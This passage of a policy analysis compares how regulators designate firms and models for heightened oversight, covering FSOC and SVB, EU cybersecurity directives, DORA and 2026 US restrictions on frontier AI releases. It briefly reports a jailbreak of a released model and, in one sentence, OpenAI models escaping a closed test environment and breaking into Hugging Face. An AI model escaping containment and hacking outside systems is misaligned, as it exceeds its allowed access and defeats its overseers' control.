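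According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026), members approved the proposal unanimously in March 2026, and staff explained that it would set the bar for designation "very high". Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, supported that. Travis Hill, who heads the agency that insures bank deposits, said designation inevitably means picking winners and losers. Jonathan Gould, the regulator of national banks, said he had been on the team that helped MetLife during its 2014 review. He called the government's treatment of the company one of the most egregious abuses of power he had seen in his career.

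Gould, a former adviser to a designated firm, was therefore voting to make designation harder. That could suggest regulatory capture, but he disclosed the connection, an elected president had nominated him, and a court had already ruled for MetLife. His vote is also an example of political control. Paul Atkins, who chairs the securities regulator, objects to the designation power itself. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he warned that an activist council could use designation to "punish companies that are not onboard". Opponents of the proposal include consumer and environmental groups, which argue in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that it would make it harder to designate firms that threaten financial stability.

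The proposal does not appear to be final. In July, staff presented the public comments and FSOC was still working on the text, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The official account of the next meeting, in September, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and earlier minutes but none on the guidance. Until FSOC adopts a final version, the 2023 guidance stays in place.

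In 2019, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) committed to asking for public comments before changing its guidance, so a later council will have to do this before changing the guidance again. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the 2026 proposal would extend this commitment to more of FSOC's methods. The next administration could still reverse the changes, but it would take longer.

### How the bank threshold rose to $250 billion

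Regional banks spent years asking Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors. In 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee in writing that banks of its size posed no systemic risk and that the stricter rules would divert money from lending.

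People with a less obvious stake also thought $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after, also favoured a higher threshold. He joined the board of Signature Bank, a growing regional bank, in 2015, but said he had reached this view earlier.

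But none of this explains why Congress chose $250 billion. The American economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have reached only about $69 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had warned that the change would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus voting in favour.

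The 2018 law raised the automatic threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those standards to banks with at least $100 billion, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains. In 2019 it used this discretion to sort large banks into four categories, with the lightest requirements for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Lael Brainard, a governor appointed by President Obama, cast the only vote against the rule.

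### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. Its customers deposited huge sums, mostly above the deposit insurance limit, and SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, just as the start-ups were spending their cash. SVB sold bonds at a loss to cover the start-ups' withdrawals, depositors panicked, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the original threshold but less than the new one.

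SVB's rapid growth also exposed a weakness in how the rules measured size. The Federal Reserve used a four-quarter average to assign banks to categories, then gave them time to adjust. SVB entered the $100 billion category in 2021 but would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. Averaging makes the thresholds harder to game, but it also delays oversight of fast-growing banks.

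In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published its own review of SVB's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review's *Key Takeaways* blame a shift towards less assertive supervision and the way the Federal Reserve adjusted its rules after the 2018 law. They attribute these changes to "external statutory changes and internal policy choices". The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, SVB would have had about 9% fewer easily sold assets than it needed in December 2022. However, it concluded, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

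Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already had the powers they needed. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* recounts that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, yet supervisors had for long periods rated its management "satisfactory" and its liquidity "strong". The stress tests might not have helped either, because the main 2022 scenario assumed falling interest rates.

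This reply explains the failure well but is weaker as a defence of the new threshold. A stricter automatic rule would have applied even if supervisors hesitated, and the review suggests that they did. On the other hand, the 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to keep strict rules for a bank of SVB's size, but officials chose the lighter treatment that the law had made possible.

The review left out one possible channel for capture, Becker's seat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Directors of these regional banks have no formal role in supervision, and nobody has shown that Becker influenced SVB's examiners. But Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, criticised the omission in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

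The dispute over who was to blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse has become part of the dispute over the rules. Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 changes, later took over Barr's role and ordered a new outside review. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, quotes her as calling the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the review's purpose as finding shortcomings in supervision, which puts little emphasis on the weaker rules.

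In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators suspected an attempt to shift blame away from deregulation. In a June letter, also published by the committee, they questioned the reviewing firm's ties to Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes. According to a further letter on the committee's site, the review was still unfinished in July, when the firm reportedly asked for more time.

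### The campaign to raise the thresholds again

The banking associations' June request for higher, indexed thresholds was part of a longer campaign. More than 50 bank trade groups had sent regulators a joint letter on thresholds in July 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complains that regulators have not regularly reviewed or indexed the thresholds, even though they acknowledged in 2019 that thresholds should reflect growth.

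Thirteen Republican senators made a similar case in their *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026). They calculated that the economy had grown 49% in dollar terms since 2019, so banks could cross a threshold without becoming riskier relative to the financial system. They asked for one immediate increase, followed by automatic adjustments. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* used a slightly lower growth figure, which would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion. It estimated that five banks would leave one of the stricter categories and two would fall below the large-bank threshold.

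Automatic indexing would give banks one less reason to lobby, since they would no longer have to ask for each increase. But the starting year matters as much as the formula, because indexing from 2019 preserves the much larger increase that banks won in 2018. Legislators who want indexing to protect a threshold from political pressure would first have to agree that the current number is right.

### Legislators and officials under pressure

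A higher statutory threshold also benefits a company's competitors, so each company has a reason to leave the lobbying to others, although trade associations help them share the cost. Legislators vote on the threshold in public, and the result can last a long time. Congress did not bring the bank threshold back down even after SVB failed.

With designation, a company keeps the whole benefit of its lobbying, and outsiders may never learn that it lobbied. A designated company can also wait for a friendlier administration, as Prudential did. The power to designate may remain in the law for years without officials using it.

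Frontier AI may be more exposed to both kinds of pressure than banking was in 2018. If only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, each has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying. The people the rules protect are as scattered as the households in the banking example.

The FRONTIER Act would add to this imbalance because it would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. A company that wanted a higher threshold could lobby either Congress or the Under Secretary, while anyone who wanted a lower one would have to persuade Congress.

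When officials decide which models to designate, their decisions not to act need a public record. Legislators could require them to publish a written explanation, with secrets removed, whenever they reject their own experts' recommendation to designate a model. The EU's Scientific Panel could make such a recommendation through its alerts, but people could hold the Commission to account only if they knew an alert existed.

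## Critical infrastructure and the problem of consistency

Even officials who resist lobbying can disagree about the same case, and then a company's duties depend on who reviewed it. FSOC has designated too few firms to show whether it treats similar firms consistently. Cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, offers better evidence. The EU asked 28 governments to apply one written standard, and the results differed so much that it replaced the standard with a rule based on organization size.

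### One standard, 28 governments

The EU's first network security directive, known as NIS, dates from 2016. It required "operators of essential services" to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, but left each member state to decide which companies those were. An operator had to meet three criteria:

1. It provides a service that is essential for critical social or economic activities.
2. The service depends on network and information systems.
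3. An incident would significantly disrupt the service.

Governments had to look in seven sectors, including energy, banking and health. To judge how disruptive an incident would be, they could consider factors such as a company's market share or its number of users.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) compared the number of operators that countries had identified. Cyprus had identified 20 and Finland 10,897, mostly because Finland's method included a very large number of health-care operators. The average was 633, or about 205 without Finland. Larger countries tended to identify more operators, but countries of nearly the same size differed widely.

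| Country (each with 10 to 11 million people) | Essential services listed in the seven sectors | Operators identified |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 31 | 50 |
| Greece | 30 | 67 |
| Sweden | 27 | 326 |
| Portugal | 26 | 1,250 |

These counts don't prove that officials judged similar companies differently, since a country with many small water companies could reasonably have more operators than one with a few big ones. The directive didn't require governments to name the operators, so the Commission couldn't check how two countries had treated the same company.

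The thresholds are stronger evidence. Most governments had turned the standard into numbers, but each chose its own. For example, Germany and the UK covered companies that keep the official records connecting internet domain names to computers if they managed at least 250,000 domains. The threshold was 100,000 in Denmark and Poland, 50,000 in Austria and Ireland, 25,000 in Sweden, and just over 1,000 in Slovakia. Denmark and Slovakia have similar populations, but their thresholds differed by a factor of about 100. A company managing 60,000 domains in each of these eight countries would have been covered in four of them.

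Numerical thresholds did not make the governments consistent, because no one had required them to agree on the numbers. Their methods also differed. One government put seven factors into a formula, some used thresholds only as a preliminary screen, and France had no official thresholds for digital infrastructure.

Governments also disagreed about which services were essential. France listed seven kinds of rail service, including passenger transport and train maintenance. Finland listed only track and traffic management, and Italy listed no rail services.

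As a safeguard, the directive required a government to consult the others before deciding on an operator that worked in several countries. The European Commission found that only two governments had done this comprehensively. Some governments had finished their own lists before the others were ready to talk. Some regarded the names of operators as classified and had no secure way to send them. Some thought the consultations were meant to align their thresholds, while others thought they only had to inform each other.

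### A size rule with exceptions

The second directive, NIS2, followed in 2022. It covers medium-sized and larger companies in listed sectors. Under the EU's usual definition, a company is at least medium-sized if it has at least 50 staff, or if both its turnover and its balance sheet exceed €10 million. According to the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, this uniform criterion was meant to "eliminate the wide divergences among Member States". Large companies in the most critical sectors are generally classed as "essential" and supervised most closely, while most others are classed as "important" and supervised less.

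The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the text of NIS2, also covers some organisations of any size. A few of these exceptions are as easy to apply as the size rule, such as those for telecoms networks and for the registries that run domain endings like .fr or .eu. Others need judgement, because a government can include a small company if it is the country's only provider of an essential service, or if a disruption could significantly affect public safety or create systemic risk. Like the Digital Markets Act, NIS2 combines a numerical threshold with additions made by officials, but companies cannot rebut its size rule as they can the Digital Markets Act's presumption.

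NIS2 almost certainly covers far more companies than the old directive. Under that directive, 25 countries had identified about 15,800 operators, more than two-thirds of them in Finland. Member states had to list the companies covered by NIS2 and report the totals to the Commission by April 2025, but no EU-wide count appears to be public.

In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026), the European Commission acknowledged problems in interpreting which companies NIS2 covers, including health-care providers, electricity producers and chemical companies. A company's sector may be harder to check than its size. Read literally, the size rule could treat a furniture maker with 60 employees as an electricity producer because it sells spare power from its rooftop solar panels. The proposal would cover electricity producers only if their total capacity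 exceeded 1 megawatt.

The proposal would also apply the normal size rule to companies that run parts of the domain name system, which NIS2 currently covers regardless of size. It would move most "small mid-caps", a new category for companies somewhat above medium size, from the essential tier to the important one. But it would add providers of the EU's digital identity wallets of any size, because an incident could affect so many people. Three years after the EU adopted a uniform rule, the Commission was proposing to adjust it sector by sector, though now for the whole EU.

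### The secret American list

The United States tried designation by a single national official. Congress considered cybersecurity bills for critical infrastructure in 2011 and 2012 but passed none, according to the Congressional Research Service, so President Obama issued *Executive Order 13636* in February 2013. Section 9 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have "catastrophic regional or national effects". The Secretary had to apply "consistent, objective criteria", update the list every year, and leave out commercial IT products and consumer IT services.

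With one list and one official in charge, the states could not each interpret the standard differently. But the government notifies the owners confidentially. Although they learn the basis for the decision and can ask for reconsideration, they can't compare their case with those of companies left off the list. Outsiders can't test whether the criteria are consistent either. The department seems to have doubted its method. DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018) recommended exploring "a more functions-based approach", which would start from what the infrastructure does.

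Companies had little reason to fight over the list, because the order offered listed companies help, such as priority for security clearances, and kept its cybersecurity programme voluntary. Attempts to attach greater consequences to such a list have failed. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel created by Congress, proposed that operators report incidents in return for some protection from liability and access to government resources. PubKGroup describes disagreement in Congress over whether reporting should be mandatory, and a debate over whether to include cloud providers.

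A 2021 U.S. House bill, the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act*, would have required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a process for identifying the most important infrastructure, but Congress did not pass it. CISA began its own list anyway, though only Congress could attach "benefits and burdens" to it, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Working on Identifying Critical Infrastructure*. CISA was also responsible for another list, of assets whose loss would have catastrophic effects, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) called on the agency to set its priorities better.

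### A reporting rule for 316,000 organisations

Congress made incident reporting mandatory in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but left CISA to define who has to report. The agency proposed a broad trigger in April 2024. An organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors would be covered if it exceeded the government's size limit for a small business or met a test specific to its sector. CISA estimated that this would cover more than 316,000 organisations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). They would have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

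CISA expected over 200,000 reports and a total cost of $2.6 billion by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. That averages less than one report and about $8,200 per covered organisation over roughly a decade, including the government's own costs. Because these duties are light, covering many unimportant companies does limited harm, and missing an attack that is about to spread could do much more.

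Many companies disagreed. Critics argued that CISA had defined covered entities much more broadly than Congress intended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). In early 2026 CISA asked whether it should change or drop the size test, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, by the law firm Wiley. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that many participants at the meetings that followed wanted the test dropped, but CISA made no commitment.

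Dropping the size test would require more work than it seems. Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused on Scope and Burden* explains that the proposal has no other test for dams, commercial facilities, and food and agriculture. Without the size test, no organisation would be covered for its role in those three sectors unless CISA wrote new criteria. Sector tests can be more accurate than a general size test, but somebody has to work out what matters in each sector.

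CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted in October that the government had not released the text, so companies could not tell how far CISA had narrowed the scope or whether the rule would cover them, four and a half years after the law passed.

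### One decision for the whole EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, relies on official judgement at EU level rather than in each country. It lets three EU financial regulators jointly designate the outside technology companies that are critical to banks and insurers, and supervise them directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

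The regulators start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They and national authorities then assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, what role it plays in critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier they consider critical can respond before the final decision, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

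In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 companies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM and the data company Bloomberg. It includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA measures how much the financial system depends on a supplier, so their absence shows little about how dangerous their models are. If banks came to rely heavily on one AI developer, the regulators could consider designating it under the same criteria.

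Under DORA, Amazon gets one decision for the whole EU, based on data that financial firms report under common rules. This prevents the kind of disagreement that the 2016 directive produced, but it doesn't guarantee that the regulators treated all the candidates alike. The list gives only names, so outsiders can't compare the 19 designated suppliers with those that narrowly missed designation.

### Several governments judging the same model

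Governments should find it easier to agree on which AI models need heightened oversight than on which infrastructure is critical. A power company matters most where it supplies power, but a model can do the same things in Paris and Chicago. Governments could still reach different results if they tested a model differently or accepted different levels of risk. Outside evaluators already use different threat models and scoring rubrics, and the EU and American states have set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

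Having several governments decide separately also changes the overall chance of error. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of wrongly designating a harmless model, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In practice they would often miss the same models, so the second figure is far too optimistic. But if a developer applies the strictest government's requirements everywhere, disagreement among governments brings more dangerous models under oversight and also burdens more harmless ones. If the developer instead withholds the model from the strict country, people elsewhere get no extra protection.

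A single decision-maker avoids this, as in the EU, where the Commission already designates general-purpose models for all member states. Countries that want to keep the decision could at least share test results and apply their own views about acceptable risk. They would need to agree in advance on secure channels and on the purpose of the exchange. European governments had settled neither when they were supposed to consult each other about infrastructure.

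Governments could also measure consistency directly by having two teams of officials judge the same models from the same evidence without seeing each other's conclusions. If the teams disagreed on 20 of 100 models, governments would know they needed clearer criteria or better-trained reviewers before attaching heavy duties to designation. Perfect agreement would not show that the teams were right, because both could make the same mistake. Similarly, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, could be applied consistently and still wrongly treat every furniture maker with solar panels as a power company.

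## The United States in 2026 and designation without published criteria

In 2026, American officials began to decide which AI models companies could release, and to whom. They published no standard for these decisions, whereas the standard that Europe's governments disagreed about was public.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government through Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer mentions reports that Mythos found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that this ability can help hospitals and banks repair their software, but attackers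 could use it to shut them down.

Mythos and similar models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, led the White House to change its position on oversight, according to Mondaq. President Trump rejected an early draft of the executive order, which gave the government 90 days to review a model, because he thought it might hold back innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The review period, one of the few numbers in the order, was therefore set by political bargaining.

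On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relies on classified NSA tests and voluntary participation. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes a White House post from the same day: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

### Ninety minutes to comply

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. American and British officials had reviewed it beforehand, according to CEPA, a think tank.

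At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to limit access to US citizens alone, so it disabled both models for everyone.

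Officials acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning about it apparently came from Amazon. It also cites an official who told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. CEPA doubts that the problem was serious and says the complaint amounted to saying that the model could "fix buggy code".

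The classified tests in the June order did not exist yet, so officials used export law instead. Their letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such notices to companies selling chip technology to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

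Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days without public access.

### GPT-5.6 and an informal request

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general launch, but officials asked for a limited one. OpenAI agreed, though it objected to making such a process "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing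 System*.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That seems likely, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would otherwise have refused.

The two companies also got very different treatment. OpenAI kept some customers and waited 12 days, while Anthropic lost all its customers for both models within hours. The difference may be justified, since Fable 5 was already public and Anthropic had declined to pause. But Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Without criteria or published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to the models or to the companies.

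### A seven-page framework that nobody has published

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers would share their models. The White House finished it by the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings.

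Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The reported wording doesn't mention hacking, so it is unclear whether the risk has to involve hacking or could be another danger, such as helping to design a pathogen.

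Open-weight models are exempt, but officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The framework therefore leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If open-weight models are only six to seven months behind on hacking, as Epoch AI estimated, the framework covers each new ability for a fairly short time before people can download a similar model.

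A review can last up to 30 days. The developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review and have asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. A review at that stage would come too late to prevent an accident during earlier testing. In July, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in about five days.

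Early access goes to "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the documents, says the government hasn't published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

The lawsuit has produced only a list of documents. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access. The first is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing individual partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

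The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, and the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the framework does not seem to have been published by early December.

### How a developer can object

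The order provides no appeal process, and nothing public suggests that the framework adds one. The Brennan Center points out that nobody has explained what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix. Because participation is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would risk another export-control letter.

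HSF Kramer's lawyers advise companies in this position to consider negotiating, which may get faster and better results than a lawsuit. This is sensible for a single company, but a private settlement produces no ruling or written reasons, so the next developer learns little from it. Customers who lose access have even less say. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the June directive, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business.

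### Licensing in practice, or voluntary cooperation

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system, but the steps together did. Officials now set the standard for models, choose the early users and influence the release date. He worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a favoured rival releases its own. Neither is known to have happened, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In October, he was still asking in Lawfare which models the framework covers and who has seen it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

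Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers may benefit, because they help write the rules and the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay within a circle of trusted partners. One law firm was already urging companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming a partner. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

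Critics on the right agree with much of this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, says the system is in practice involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach.

The objection that officials had no legal basis is stronger for some actions than for others. The June order invokes no statute, and public accounts of the GPT-5.6 request mention none. The letter to Anthropic probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Rozenshtein calls that authority "plausible". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the harder question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

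The administration's first defence is that participation is voluntary, and the order says that it authorises no mandatory licensing. But companies have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse a request, because the government has already shut down the models of a company that did.

The second defence is that publication would harm national security. That is a good reason to hide test questions, but not the length of a review, the criteria for trusted partners or how to appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be reasons to classify the benchmark, told Mitchell that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about.

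The administration's best argument is speed. No statute set a limit on a model's hacking ability, yet officials acted within days of Fable 5's release and, according to CEPA, within 24 hours of the complaint. The emergency procedure for drugs requires 30 days' notice, which would have been far too long if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared. But a day is very little time to check a complaint about a model that the government had already reviewed. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or because the problem was never that serious.

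### Whether 10²⁶ operations would have singled out these models

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published the training compute of Mythos 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot check whether these models exceeded the American threshold. All three probably did, since they were among the most advanced models of mid-2026, but so did many others. The 2025 forecast of model numbers has a median of 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026. If that is about right, the threshold would cover about eight models for each one that officials restricted.

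Training compute also doesn't measure what alarmed officials in June. If Fable 5 is Mythos with added safeguards, the two have almost the same training compute, although Anthropic considered only Fable 5 safe to sell to the public. A jailbreak makes the public version more dangerous without changing its training compute.

The threshold could still have helped as a first filter, because officials would have known months earlier which models to test. At $2 million each, as in the earlier example, testing all 24 would cost $48 million. That is a small sum for an industry in which one company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing. A law based on compute would also have covered large open-weight models, which the framework leaves out.

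### Independent testers and published criteria

The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, warned that nobody outside has a chance to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
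- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those organisations do.

The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They are less independent of the government, because they would be appointed by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a badly designed test without making the test public. But a developer still couldn't predict whether its model would be covered unless the government also published the level of ability that qualifies a model for oversight.

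Conner wants Congress to go further and give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show that such a power could work quickly. In an urgent case, the Secretary of Commerce could have stopped Fable 5 at once, and for longer than 18 days. But the Secretary would first have had to make a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. Officials could therefore have acted quickly under published criteria if the law had already given them such a power.

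Published criteria would have made it easier to plan and to check whether Anthropic and OpenAI got equal treatment. Other problems in 2026 came from officials' discretion. Even with published criteria, officials would have had to decide how far to trust another company's warning and whether it outweighed their own earlier review. People close to the president could still have pressed for shorter reviews.

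The shutdown was so broad for a different reason. Export law let officials restrict access by nationality, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. A law written for AI could let officials start with a smaller step, such as requiring the developer to fix the jailbreak within a few days or to switch off the model's hacking abilities until the fix is ready.

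## What courts have done with designations and thresholds

Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk when it negotiated an end to the June shutdown. That case and a few others give some evidence on the sixth question, legal durability. The American cases mostly concern designations, and the European ones mostly numerical thresholds.

### MetLife v. FSOC

The insurer MetLife is the only company that has sued to overturn a designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife after its staff had met with the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a judge could overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that doesn't let judges substitute their own view for the agency's. Judge Rosemary Collyer nevertheless rescinded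 the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

FSOC can designate only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets related to them. MetLife first argued that it met neither test because foreign insurance didn't count. More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were abroad, so excluding foreign insurance would have put it below 85% on both. The judge disagreed, partly because the law counts any assets "related to" financial activities, which clearly include foreign insurance subsidiaries.

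MetLife did better when it attacked FSOC's reasoning. FSOC's 2012 guidance sorted its criteria into two groups. The first, which included a company's debt and reliance on short-term funding, was meant to show how vulnerable the company was to financial distress, and the second how much damage its distress would do. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used both groups only to assess the damage and never asked how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that it had not changed its policy.

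FSOC had also promised to treat a company as a threat only if its distress could cause "significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that it had assumed this damage instead of estimating it. For example, FSOC noted that the holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife's securities "could" lose money, but didn't project how much they would lose or what would happen next. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which would have protected some of MetLife's creditors. FSOC answered that creditors might sell the collateral in a hurry and push down prices, but it didn't estimate that effect either.

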